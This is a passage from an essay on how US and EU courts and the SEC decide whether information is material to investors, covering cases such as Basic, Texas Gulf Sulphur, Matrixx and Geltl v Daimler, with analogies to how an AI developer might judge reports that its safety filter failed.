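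Statements of opinion, such as "We believe our model is safe to release", are harder to judge. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, said in a document used to sell its shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. The funds alleged that one of Omnicare's attorneys had warned of a "heightened risk" of liability over a particular contract.

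The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. If the biology developer's managers honestly thought the model was safe, they would not have misstated a fact, even if someone later misused it. They would have misstated one if they did not believe what they wrote, or if they gave a false reason for it, such as "because our filter stopped every attempt in testing".

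An honest opinion can still mislead by omission. The Court reasoned that investors expect a formal statement of belief to rest on a meaningful inquiry and to fit what the company knows. A developer that had run no tests, or had overruled its own safety staff, could mislead investors by writing "we believe" without disclosing this. But investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. In the Court's example, a company need not mention one junior attorney's doubts if six senior colleagues approved. The researcher's three successes fall between these cases, and a court would also consider the surrounding text. An opinion with a plain warning that the filter sometimes fails would be harder to challenge.

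*Omnicare* is mainly about when a statement is misleading. The Court treated materiality as a separate requirement and told the lower court to consider whether the attorney's warning would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the Court about false statements but not about omissions. In his view, someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. He feared that investors would attack any mistaken opinion by calling the inquiry behind it inadequate. The majority answered that a plaintiff must identify particular omitted facts about the inquiry or the company's knowledge, which it called "no small task". Scalia's worry could be serious for AI developers, since experts often disagree about how much testing a model needs.

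The majority's reasoning is also relevant to policies that depend on what "we believe", as Google's does for new versions of a model. If Google told investors it believed its safety justification still held for a new version, they could expect it to have made some inquiry first. But *Omnicare* would not apply if Google reached the same view privately and published nothing, because there would be no statement to mislead anyone.

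### What investors should care about, or what moves the price

Judges who agree on the wording of the test still disagree about how to decide what a reasonable investor considers important. Some ask what a sensible person ought to care about, while others look at how the share price changed when the information came out.

The argument for using prices to judge materiality assumes an efficient market, in which the price of a widely traded share quickly absorbs public information. If important news changes what investors will pay, then news that doesn't move the price was probably unimportant. Judge Tallman argued this in his 2003 dissent in *84 Employer-Teamster Joint Council Pension Trust Fund v. America West Holding Corp.*, a case about airline maintenance. America West's shares closed at $28 the day before the *Wall Street Journal* reported that regulators were considering penalties against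 the airline. They rose to $28⅛ on the day of the report, and rose again when the airline announced a $5 million settlement. Tallman called this "the market's collective yawn" and thought it strong evidence that reasonable investors did not care. Prices are also public, so a judge who uses them relies less on her own ideas about investing.

His colleagues let the suit proceed. By Tallman's account, they thought that markets are subject to distortions and that the airline had kept the price up by assuring investors that the settlement would not affect its operations. The investors argued that the market's real reaction came in September, when the price fell after poor quarterly results. Tallman replied that they had not shown that the maintenance problems caused those results.

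The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, has gone further than treating the share price as evidence. Its leading case, *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), concerned two weight-loss drugs sold by American Home Products. Judge Alito's opinion took the shareholders' allegations as true. On that account, the company knew by November 1995 of at least 31 cases of heart-valve abnormalities among European users and had told the drug regulator about eight. In March 1997 cardiologists at two American institutions told the company of 17 more. The public learned of 24 American cases on 8 July, in announcements stressing that nobody had proved a causal link, and the share price did not fall. On 12 September the regulator told the company that 92 of 291 users in a survey had abnormalities. The company withdrew the drugs on the next business day, and its shares fell by about 5 per cent. Two days later they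 fell by about 6 per cent more, when newspapers reported that the company had known of possible problems since March and faced heavy liability.

The trial judge held that the data released in July were immaterial as a matter of law because the price had not reacted, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. The appeals court applied the same approach to the drug maker Merck, which had partly disclosed a questionable accounting practice. Merck's shares fell sharply only two months later, when a newspaper worked out the full financial effect. According to LexPlug's *In Re Merck & Co. Securities Litigation*, a case summary, the court considered only the immediate price reaction and found the disclosure immaterial. Suffolk University's *Circuit Split* (2021) describes the appeals courts as divided over whether price movement settles the question of materiality.

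Economists can measure the market's reaction to news with an event study, which compares a share's price movement that day with its usual movements. In *Price Impact, Materiality, and Halliburton II* (2015), Ferrell and Roper, who have both worked as experts in securities cases, showed how such a study can miss a lie. In one of their examples, investors expect earnings of $1.10 a share and the company falsely reports $1.11. Investors may care about the extra cent, but its effect on the price is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In another, investors expect $0.10, the company reports $0.10, and the truth is $0.09. The price doesn't move because the lie confirmed what investors already expected. A false assurance that a product remains safe has the same effect. In such cases, an economist would have to estimate how the price would have moved if the company had told the truth.

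The Supreme Court formally treats price impact and materiality as separate questions. Under *Amgen* (2013), investors need not prove materiality before a court lets them sue as a class, but under *Halliburton II* (2014), the company can defeat class treatment at that stage by showing that its statement did not affect the price. Ferrell and Roper doubt that the distinction matters much in practice, since both questions can depend on the same event study. They found eight lower-court rulings on companies' attempts to show no price impact, and only one attempt had succeeded, in part. The issue still arises in product-safety cases. In 2025, the Third Circuit reviewed a class action over Johnson & Johnson's statements about its talc products, in which the trial judge had found that the company failed to show that its alleged misstatements had not affected the price.

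Opinions on price evidence partly follow the interests of those who hold them. In *Amgen*, SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, filed a brief, *Amgen v. Connecticut Retirement Plans*, that presented an event study as one way to establish materiality. The National Association of Shareholder and Consumer Attorneys, which represents investors' lawyers, filed a brief, *Amgen v. Connecticut Retirement Plans and Trust Funds*, that called price evidence an unworkable proxy.

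When judges reason about what investors ought to care about, they may imagine an investor far more rational than most real ones. Padfield cites the law professor David Hoffman, who argued that courts have in effect imposed a "duty" on shareholders to investigate, weigh risks coldly and ignore optimistic talk. Padfield suggests surveying investors about what they consider important, as courts already allow in false-advertising cases.

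Share prices are better used as evidence of materiality than as its definition. *TSC* concerned a shareholder vote, and a fact can matter to a voter without changing what anyone would pay for a share. The Court also required only that a fact be significant in a shareholder's deliberations, whereas a price moves only if some traders change their decisions. A sharp price movement is therefore stronger evidence that a fact was material than a flat price is that it was immaterial.

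The difference is large for AI developers. A developer without listed shares has no share price to consult, and investors in a listed one may be right to ignore a danger that would harm only other people. Even when the harm will eventually cost the company money, the share price can fall too late. A drug-safety team that waited for it to fall would have done nothing in July 1997 about the 24 heart-valve cases.

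## Balancing probability against magnitude

Investors often care about a fact because it may lead to something else, such as a new mine, a merger or a wave of lawsuits. When that event is uncertain, judges have trouble deciding whether a reasonable investor would find the fact important. American courts usually weigh the event's probability against the size of its effects, a method they took from a case about mining shares.

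### One drill hole in Ontario

Texas Gulf Sulphur began exploring in eastern Canada in 1957. According to *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, the company's aerial surveys found many places where the rock had unusual electrical conductivity, including one near Timmins, Ontario. In November 1963 the company drilled its first hole there, 655 feet deep. Its chief geologist looked at the core, the column of rock the drill brought up, and estimated that 599 feet of it averaged 1.15 per cent copper and 8.64 per cent zinc. A chemical assay in early December found similar averages of 1.18 per cent copper and 8.26 per cent zinc over 602 feet, along with 3.94 ounces of silver per ton. One of the company's geophysicists and four of its expert witnesses had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in a deposit of this kind.

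The company wanted to buy the rest of the land, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other officers and directors. The company hid the hole, deliberately drilled a worthless core nearby, and did no more drilling until 31 March 1964. The court accepted the land purchases as a legitimate reason for secrecy, but held that anyone who knew a material fact could not trade the company's stock until the public knew it too.

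Before the drilling, several insiders and the people they were said to have tipped off owned 1,135 shares. By the end of March they owned 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price for a limited time. Some had never bought a call before, or even a share in the company.

In April new holes struck more copper, and on 11 April two New York newspapers reported what sounded like a rich find. The next day the company issued a press release in which its executive vice president said the reports were exaggerated, the drilling "has not been conclusive", and any statement about the size of the deposit would be premature. The SEC's experts later calculated that the company had already found between 6.2 and 8.3 million tons of ore. The company's experts replied that nobody could have calculated this at the time, because nobody knew whether the ore was continuous. On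 16 April the company announced at least 25 million tons. The SEC Historical Society gives the deposit's reported value as $2 billion. The shares rose from $17⅜ at the close on the day drilling began to $58¼ by 15 May.

The trial judge ruled that the drilling results did not become material until 9 April, after several holes had shown there might be enough ore to mine. He thought the first hole was too "remote" to count. He also wanted a conservative test, because people often bring these lawsuits with the benefit of hindsight. The company's experts had all testified that a single core cannot prove there is a body of ore, let alone a mine.

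The Second Circuit did not dispute the experts' point about geology, but it reversed the ruling because it thought the trial judge had applied the wrong legal standard. The materiality of a fact about an uncertain event depends "at any given time" on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against "the anticipated magnitude of the event", considered "in light of the totality of the company activity".

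Under this formula, nobody had to show that a mine existed, or even that one was more likely than not. The court described the chance of a mine only as "more than marginal" and put more weight on how big the mine could be. The core was remarkably rich, it lay close enough to the surface to suggest cheap open-pit mining, and the surrounding anomaly was large. The court also counted speculators, who buy shares because of chances like this, as reasonable investors and gave them the same protection as anyone else.

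The court also found evidence in how people reacted. A Canadian broker testified that a 200-foot core is very significant and that 600 feet is "just beyond your wildest imagination". The judges were more impressed by the insiders' own purchases, calling these the only truly objective evidence of materiality. The insiders had little to lose, because if the deposit had proved worthless, the public would never have heard about it and the price would barely have fallen. The court saw no reason why outside investors, given the same information, would have been less tempted to buy.

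In the formula, "indicated" probability means what the evidence suggested at the time, so the first hole would have been just as material in November 1963 if later drilling had found nothing. This is difficult for judges to apply because they know what happened later. Madden (2015), in *Significance and the Materiality Tautology*, points out that a company decides what is material beforehand while a court can check the decision only afterwards, a process he calls "fraught with bias and unfairness". Because the formula also refers to the company's whole activity, a given discovery counts for more at a small firm. Witnesses in the case described smaller mining companies whose shares had risen sharply merely because they owned land near a possible strike.

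The engineer at the biology developer dismissed the researcher's report because no one had repeated its results, an argument much like the mining experts'. He may have been right that three successes in fifty attempts do not establish that the model is dangerous. Under the Second Circuit's approach, he would still have to consider how likely the report made it that the model was dangerous, and how severe the harm would be.

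### The merger talks at Basic

The Supreme Court adopted the formula twenty years later in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), a case about a company that made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. According to the opinion, Combustion Engineering had wanted to buy Basic since the mid-1960s but held back over antitrust concerns until regulators changed their position in 1976. That September, Combustion's representatives began meeting and telephoning Basic's officers and directors, and a Combustion planning document from October listed the objective "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million".

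In October 1977, after heavy trading had pushed Basic's shares to a new high, the company's president told a Cleveland newspaper that it was not in merger negotiations with any company. In September 1978 Basic told the New York Stock Exchange that management knew of no development that would explain the trading. It repeated this to shareholders in November. On 19 December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that the denials had kept the price too low.

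Basic wanted the Court to adopt a bright-line rule that some appeals courts already used. Under that rule, merger talks were immaterial until the two companies had reached an "agreement-in-principle" on the price and structure of the deal. Its supporters gave three reasons:

- Early talks often collapse, so news of them could give investors false hope.
- Companies need secrecy to negotiate, partly because publicity can attract rival bidders.
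- Managers need a clear rule that they can follow.

The Court rejected all three. It answered the first by quoting another court's remark that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger may fail. It reasoned that secrecy may justify delaying an announcement but has nothing to do with whether investors would find the talks important. As for clarity, a rule that makes one event decisive in every case will sometimes include trivial facts or leave out important ones. Under the rule Basic proposed, a company could have lied about talks that were one meeting away from a deal.

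The appeals court in the case had held that even unimportant talks become material once a company denies them, because the denial is then untrue. The Supreme Court also rejected this, since Rule 10b-5 covers only statements that mislead investors about a material fact. Suppose another firm had telephoned Basic once, asked whether it was for sale, and never called again. If Basic denied receiving the call, it would be lying, but few investors would care. Similarly, a developer's public denial of a safety flaw may be serious in itself, but it does not make the flaw more dangerous.

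The U.S. Supreme Court replaced both rules with the formula from *Texas Gulf Sulphur*. It agreed with Judge Friendly, who had reasoned in an earlier case that being acquired in a merger is the most important event for a small company, because the company then ceases to exist. Talks about such a merger can therefore become material earlier than talks about a less important deal, even though most early talks fail.

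The Court said that, to estimate probability, a judge or jury should look for signs of interest at the highest levels of the companies, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, and negotiations between the principals or their intermediaries. To estimate magnitude, they should consider the size of the two companies and how far the likely offer exceeds the market price. None of these facts is necessary or sufficient by itself. A board could pass a resolution about a deal that nobody expects to happen, and two chief executives could nearly settle a merger before either board has met.

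The Court also cited earlier decisions as examples. In one, merger talks were material although the merger was still less than probable, because it would have raised earnings per share very substantially. In another, the talks were material before the parties had discussed terms. The contacts were not material in two other cases, one involving an offer to negotiate that the target never acknowledged and that came to nothing within two days, and the other involving mere "overtures".

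All six justices who took part agreed on how to judge materiality, though two disagreed with another part of the decision. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether Basic's own talks were material. It also left open whether the same approach applies to other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts.

### A merger in numbers

The prices from the case show how the balancing can work. Basic's shares traded at $20 around the first denial, and the final offer was $46. Suppose that an investor in 1977 could have foreseen that offer, and that the shares would have stayed at $20 if the talks had failed. A merger would then bring a gain of $26 a share, and the expected gain would be $26 multiplied by the chance of a merger.

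| Chance of a merger | Expected gain per share | As a percentage of the $20 price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.26 | 1.3% |
| 10% | $2.60 | 13% |
| 50% | $13.00 | 65% |
| 90% | $23.40 | 117% |

With a 10 per cent chance of success, the merger talks would probably collapse, but news of them would still be worth $2.60 a share. The sale of a warehouse that would add $1 a share and is 90 per cent certain has an expected gain of only 90 cents. An investor has more reason to care about the unlikely merger than about the nearly certain sale, which is why the Court would not wait for an agreement in principle.

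The size of the effect also depends on what investors already believe. If rumours had persuaded them that a merger had a 10 per cent chance, the shares should already trade at about $22.60. Learning that the chance was 30 per cent would add another $5.20. Something like this may have happened at Basic, whose shares rose to just over $30 while the company was issuing denials. Justice White, in his separate opinion, suspected that many investors had not believed the denials.

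The Supreme Court did not do this multiplication, and there are good reasons not to treat it as the legal test. The table provides no cut-off. A reasonable investor would surely care about $2.60 and might or might not care about 26 cents, and the Court set no threshold for the probability, the magnitude or the product. It quoted with approval an advisory committee's view that materiality is a matter of judgement and that "it is not possible to translate this into a numerical formula".

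The probability and magnitude are also less certain than they look. Nobody in 1977 knew that Combustion would pay $46, and a board resolution is evidence of serious interest but doesn't show whether the chance of a merger is 20 per cent or 60. Two events with the same expected value can also differ in importance. A certain loss of 20 cents and a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole $20 come to the same amount on average, but someone with most of her savings in the company may worry much more about the second. The Court ultimately asked what significance a reasonable investor would attach to the information, and multiplying probability by magnitude is only one way to assess that.

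### The SEC's "reasonably likely" standard

The annual and quarterly reports of companies listed in the United States must include a discussion by management of the company's results and of known trends and uncertainties that could affect future results. The SEC has chosen a different standard for this discussion. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989) sets out a two-step test. Management first asks whether a known event or uncertainty is likely to "come to fruition". If it concludes that this is not reasonably likely, it need not disclose the matter. If it cannot reach that conclusion, it must assume that the event will happen and disclose it, unless it judges that a material effect on the company is not reasonably likely. Both judgements must be objectively reasonable at the time.

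The SEC illustrated the second step with a company that the Environmental Protection Agency has named as potentially responsible for cleaning up hazardous waste at three sites. The company is still investigating and does not know how much the work will cost, whether other polluters will pay a share, or whether its insurance applies. Because management cannot rule out a material effect, it must disclose the problem despite these unknowns.

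In a footnote, the SEC called the test from *Basic*, then just over a year old, "inapposite" to these disclosures. It also let companies leave preliminary merger talks out of the discussion if no other rule required disclosure and they thought publicity would endanger the deal. Basic could therefore have omitted its talks from this part of its reports, but it could not have lied about them.

The SEC reconsidered the question when it amended the rules in 2020. One commenter wanted it to adopt the *Basic* test, calling it simple and familiar. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) rejects the suggestion because the test could lead companies to disclose events that are "large in potential magnitude but low in probability". It adds that the test grew out of mergers, whose probability, timing and effects "may be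 readily estimated", and that other uncertainties can be harder to judge. The last argument is odd, since the Supreme Court turned to the formula because the outcome of merger talks is so hard to predict. The worry about too much disclosure is more convincing. *Basic* was about companies that chose to speak and allegedly misled people, while this rule requires every company to disclose information, and almost any business can think of dozens of improbable disasters.

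The SEC kept the "reasonably likely" threshold and set no percentage for it. A company does not have to disclose a known event if its occurrence is remote. The agency told companies to consider whether an event is "likely", but it also included events that are "not remote". An event with a 20 per cent chance is neither likely nor remote in ordinary English. If its effect would be material, the company has to decide whether a reasonable investor would think that omitting it significantly altered the mix of information. The SEC applied the same test when management cannot estimate the likelihood at all. This softens the 1989 rule a little, after companies had complained that the old wording forced them to prove a negative.

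The SEC's guidance on the Year 2000 problem illustrates both sides of this standard. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, and nobody was sure what would happen when 1999 ended. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin*, companies did not have to discuss every possible catastrophe, such as a power grid failure, unless they learned that a material disruption was reasonably likely. However, a company that had not finished assessing its own systems did have to make a disclosure, as FindLaw's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Year 2000 Disclosure Requirements* explains. So did a company that had finished and found that the consequences would be material without counting its efforts to prevent them, even if it expected those efforts to work.

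### Geltl v. Daimler

European judges have also refused to let a large effect make up for a low probability. The leading judgment is *Markus Geltl v Daimler AG* (2012), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. It concerned the departure of Jürgen Schrempp, who ran the carmaker Daimler. After the shareholders' meeting in April 2005, Schrempp was thinking about resigning early, and on 17 May he told the chairman of the supervisory board, which oversees management. Other directors heard during June and July. On 18 July Schrempp and the chairman agreed to propose his departure, on 27 July a committee backed the plan, and the next morning the full supervisory board approved it. Daimler announced the news and its share price rose sharply. Investors who had sold earlier sued, claiming the company should have told them sooner.

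Two EU directives from 2003 required companies to publish "inside information" as soon as possible. Information qualified if it was precise and unpublished, concerned the company or its securities, and was likely to affect the price of those securities significantly. Information about a future event was precise only if the event "may reasonably be expected" to occur and the information was specific enough to support a conclusion about the event's possible effect on the price.

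A German court asked the Court of Justice how probable the event had to be, and whether a lower probability would be enough if the effect on the price would be very large. The Court did not require a high probability, because insiders could then profit from information about less likely events. It excluded implausible events so that companies could tell what they had to disclose. There must be "a realistic prospect" that the event will occur, and this threshold does not change with the size of the effect. The judges reasoned that the directives required information to meet separate conditions for precision and price effect, which a sliding scale would have merged.

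The court accepted that news of an unlikely event can move a share price if the consequences would be severe enough, and that reasonable investors consider both the size of an event and its probability. But it allowed that weighing only under the price-effect condition, so an event with no realistic prospect of occurring does not qualify, however severe it would be.

The judgment is more favourable to investors on another point. Daimler's decision took more than two months and many steps, and the court held that an intermediate step can itself be precise information. Schrempp's conversation on 17 May had already happened, whatever the supervisory board decided later. The first drill hole at Timmins could be described in the same way. It is debatable whether a mine was a realistic prospect in November 1963, but the core and its contents were already facts. To meet the other conditions, the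 information would still have to be specific enough and likely enough to affect the price.

### Unlikely but enormous events

A hypothetical chemical company, whose shares trade at $20, owns a storage tank that would bankrupt it if it burst. In one version, an inspector examines the tank carefully and estimates a 1 in 200 chance that it will burst over the next year. In a second version, the inspector finds corrosion but cannot say how likely a burst is. The three approaches would treat these situations differently.

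| Approach | Chance of 1 in 200 | Chance unknown | The inspection itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court (balancing) | May be material, depending on the weight given to bankruptcy | May be material, with no fixed presumption | Evidence of probability |
| SEC ("reasonably likely") | No disclosure if management reasonably considers a burst remote | Management assumes a burst, then considers its effect and what investors would think | A known fact, but disclosure depends on the likely effect |
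| Court of Justice ("realistic prospect") | Probably excluded, however severe the effect | Depends on an overall assessment of the evidence | Could qualify as precise information in its own right |

Balancing is the only one of the three under which a court would always consider the size of the disaster, but the result is hard to predict. Multiplying 1 in 200 by $20 gives an expected loss of 10 cents a share, which a judge could easily call trivial. The figure is so small partly because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share. If the burst also killed people who live near the tank, her loss would be no larger. For an unlikely catastrophe, the result therefore depends heavily on whose losses count toward the magnitude.

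Under the SEC's standard, a company that has studied a danger and reasonably found it remote does not have to disclose it, while a company that has not studied it may have to. This gives companies a reason to investigate, but also a reason to look for a reassuring estimate, which an outsider can challenge only by showing that it was unreasonable at the time. The second step is still useful when nobody can measure the danger. The biology developer does not know whether the researcher's partial answers would have helped an attacker. If it had to assume that they would, it could not use its uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

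The first step would be dangerous to copy into an AI policy. Frontier safety frameworks exist largely because of harms that are improbable in any given year, and a developer could dismiss nearly all of them as not reasonably likely. It could also dismiss a deadly epidemic under a "realistic prospect" test, if the epidemic were the event in question. Either test would be easy to meet if the event were a failure of the filter, since the researcher had already made it fail three times. A policy that borrowed either threshold would therefore have to specify which event must be likely.

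## Numerical thresholds and weak evidence

Neither the reasonable-investor test nor the balancing of probability and magnitude gives a numerical threshold, but people who regularly decide what is "material" often want one. Accountants developed one for errors in company accounts, and the maker of a cold remedy asked the Supreme Court to adopt another for reports of side effects.

### The 5 per cent rule of thumb

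Large companies' accounts usually contain some errors, and auditors do not insist on correcting every one. US accounting standards permit this because companies need not apply them to immaterial items. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors came to treat a misstatement of less than 5 per cent as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as senior managers enriching themselves.

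Some companies exploited this. In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, then SEC chairman, complained that they deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and, when questioned, answered, "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial" (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives their interpretation of the law and is not a formal rule.

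The SEC staff described a hypothetical audit that finds several errors, which together overstate a company's net income and earnings per share by 4 per cent each. Because no figure is wrong by more than 5 per cent, the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The staff replied that a percentage can support a preliminary assumption that errors are immaterial, but relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

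A company that earned 50 cents a share but reported 52 has overstated its earnings by 4 per cent. If stock analysts had expected 51 cents, the error made a disappointing result look good, and many investors would want to know about it. The same error would matter much less if analysts had expected 40 cents.

Missing analysts' expectations is one of nine circumstances that the SEC staff thought could make a small misstatement material. They advised companies and auditors to consider whether the misstatement:

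- comes from something the company could have measured precisely, or from an estimate, and how imprecise that estimate is;
- hides a change in earnings or another trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss;
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important;
- affects whether the company is complying with regulations;
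- affects whether it is complying with the terms of its loans or other contracts;
- increases managers' pay, for instance by earning them a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

A company that leaves out $2 million of its expenses shows how much one of these circumstances can matter:

| | True figures | Reported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expenses | $501 million | $499 million |
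| Result | Loss of $1 million | Profit of $1 million |

The error is only 0.4 per cent of the company's expenses, but it makes a loss look like a profit. If a bank can demand its loan back after a loss, or managers receive a bonus for any profit, the error also changes who gets paid.

The example shows another weakness of the rule of thumb, since the result depends on which figure the error is compared with. This error is a tiny percentage of expenses but 200 per cent of the true loss. An error that turns a loss into a profit is always bigger than the loss, so a manager who wants to call it immaterial has to compare it with something else.

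The SEC staff told companies to assess each misstatement separately and then all of them together, because several immaterial misstatements may be material in combination or may accumulate over the years. A material misstatement also isn't cured by another that offsets it. For example, if a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit.

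The staff said that managers' intentions do not make a misstatement material but can be strong evidence that it is, since managers who deliberately adjust earnings presumably believe that investors will care. The Second Circuit had reasoned similarly about the insiders who bought Texas Gulf Sulphur shares. The staff also thought investors would consider it significant if managers routinely misstated earnings by just under a percentage threshold. Even an immaterial deliberate error can be illegal, because a separate law requires companies to keep reasonably accurate books.

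SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner said in an agency press release that the bulletin "does not break any new ground". Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts who discussed the bulletin on its twenty-fifth anniversary, including Turner, did not want to rewrite it, although some thought accountants might need better training in applying it.

### Zicam and the lost sense of smell

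Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a nasal spray and gel containing zinc. The New York Times reported that the company sold it as a homeopathic medicine and that investors calculated that it made up about 70 per cent of sales. The investors said Matrixx began receiving reports in 1999 that users had lost their sense of smell (anosmia).

The number of reports was in dispute. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's (2011) summary of the evidence the Supreme Court relied on, three medical experts had told Matrixx about more than ten patients, and a company official had said there were other reports. Nine people had sued in four cases, and Matrixx knew that two researchers had presented findings about a link at a national medical conference. At the hearing (Supreme Court, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc., et al. v. James Siracusano, et al*, 2011), Matrixx's lawyer said the investors had alleged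 at most 23 reports, out of millions of products sold over four years. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the company might have received more, and that the investors had not yet had a chance to search its files.

In October 2003 Matrixx told investors to expect revenue to rise by 50 to 80 per cent that year, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality in Life Sciences Securities Cases*. It also warned that lawsuits over its products could hurt the business, but didn't mention that two users of one of them, Zicam, had already sued. When the press reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints, the share price fell. Matrixx called claims linking Zicam to anosmia (loss of smell) "completely unfounded and misleading", and the price recovered. Then the television programme *Good Morning America* covered the story, and on 6 February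 2004 the shares fell 23.8 per cent, from $13.05 to $9.94. Matrixx later convened experts, who found too little evidence to say whether Zicam could cause anosmia.

Investors sued Matrixx under Rule 10b-5. The company replied that reports of side effects cannot be material unless they are statistically significant. Colds themselves can cause people to lose their sense of smell, so some Zicam users would have lost it anyway. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce at least as many cases as the company saw. Researchers usually call a result significant if this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, a convention unrelated to the accountants' rule.

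Matrixx had a reasonable point that a report of illness after using a product does not show that the product was the cause. Companies that sell medicines receive such reports almost daily. Matrixx's lawyer argued that companies cannot tell which reports regulators will act on, so without a firm standard they would have to disclose them all. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of a statistically significant link. Three federal appeals courts had already adopted the same requirement, and Gibson Dunn lists the Third Circuit's decision in *Oran*, the weight-loss drug case, as an example.

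But a company that waits for statistical significance can easily miss a real harm. Suppose a cold spray causes five in every million users to lose their sense of smell each year, and another 20 per million lose it for other reasons. A company with a million users would see 25 cases in an average year. Even if the spray were harmless, 28 or more cases would occur slightly over 5 per cent of the time, so the result would not be significant at the 5 per cent level until there were 29. The company would see that many in only about one year out of four. In practice it would probably detect the harm even less often, because many users never report their symptoms.

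The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's rule in March 2011. As Gibson Dunn explains, the Court reasoned that statistically significant data may be unavailable when a side effect is rare or subtle, and that doctors can have good grounds for suspecting a drug without such data. The FDA also sometimes acts on evidence that suggests, but does not prove, that a drug caused harm. If experts and regulators take such evidence seriously, reasonable investors sometimes will too.

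### What the Court did not decide

The decision did not make every report of a side effect material. In a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the Court wrote that the "mere existence" of such reports is not enough. "Something more is needed", and it can come from "the source, content, and context of the reports". Statistical significance is still relevant, but a fact can be material without it.

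The source, content and context of the reports about Matrixx's cold remedy all suggested that the reports were material. Some came from medical specialists. Several described the same unusual injury, and a doctor had told the company that earlier studies had found problems with putting zinc in the nose. Matrixx depended on this one product and was assuring investors that it was safe and selling well. Cooley adds that a side effect's seriousness should be compared with that of the disease. People may accept a risk of losing their sense of smell from a cancer drug, but would hardly accept it from a cold remedy.

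The Court assumed that the investors' allegations were true and decided only that their lawsuit could continue. It did not find that Zicam causes anosmia. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* stresses that the question was whether reasonable investors would care about the reports. In 2009 the FDA warned people not to use the products, and Matrixx recalled them. The warning and recall make the early reports look right in hindsight, but Matrixx's lawyer used the same history to argue that the FDA had needed five more years of evidence before it acted.

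The justices' questions at the hearing show how hard the cases in between can be. Justice Alito asked about five illnesses among ten million users. The investors' lawyer, David Frederick, said that this alone would probably not be enough to take to a jury. When Justice Scalia asked whether the answer would change if the drug were the company's only product, Frederick said it might if the five people had died and patients could easily switch to something else. He found a single reported death much harder to judge than several cases with a plausible scientific explanation. Justice Breyer worried that companies would disclose too much, publishing 4,000 pages of small print, and that the public would then ignore the reports that matter.

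### Early signs of harm

A handful of cases can be informative if the details rule out other explanations. Justice Kagan gave the Supreme Court an example in which hundreds of thousands of people use a new contact lens solution and ten go blind. Three of the ten had worn a single borrowed lens and went blind only in that eye. She assumed ten cases would not be statistically significant but said she would stop using the product and sell the company's shares. Her reaction makes sense because an illness unrelated to the solution would be unlikely to affect only the eye exposed to it in all three people.

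The outside researcher who got past the biology developer's filter in three of fifty attempts has better evidence of cause than Matrixx's doctors had. She made the requests herself and saw the model answer them, so the developer does not need a significance test to know that its filter can fail. The developer still does not know whether other people would get the same result, or how much the answers would help an attacker. The source, content and context of her report could help it decide how urgently to find out. A detailed report from an experienced researcher, about a filter that the whole safety justification depends on, deserves more attention than an anonymous forum post claiming to have beaten the filter.

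Investors and safety staff should sometimes react differently to unreliable evidence. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that if a psychic's baseless warning about Zicam would make Matrixx's shares fall by 20 per cent, investors would want to know about it. The company's lawyer answered that the law protects only reasonable investors. Roberts replied that a reasonable investor will worry if thousands of unreasonable ones are about to sell. An AI developer's shareholders might likewise worry about a baseless rumour, but the rumour would give the developer no reason to retest its model.

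### Bright lines and open standards

The 5 per cent rule and Matrixx's proposal were both bright-line rules, which settle a question by a fixed cut-off. The first argument for such rules is that they are predictable. A manager who knows the threshold can tell in advance what the law requires, and two auditors with the same figures will reach the same answer, which they may not do under an open standard. When the body that writes US accounting standards considered materiality in 1980, it cited a study that found little uniformity in auditors' judgements of it.

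A fixed rule is also cheap to apply, because a junior employee can compare two numbers without consulting a lawyer. This advantage disappears if there are too many rules, since a long list of required details costs money to compile even if each requirement is clear. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposes making the rules on disclosing executives' pay "more principles-based", partly to reduce the burden on companies.

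The better argument for bright lines is that they leave less room for self-serving judgement. Managers explaining past errors to the SEC have often argued that even errors above 5 per cent of earnings were immaterial, commonly because earnings were unusually low that year. The SEC has generally deferred to them. An AI developer that wants to keep a profitable model on sale could find equally convenient reasons why a new finding does not undermine its safety justification, but it would have more trouble explaining away a result that crossed a numerical threshold it had published in advance.

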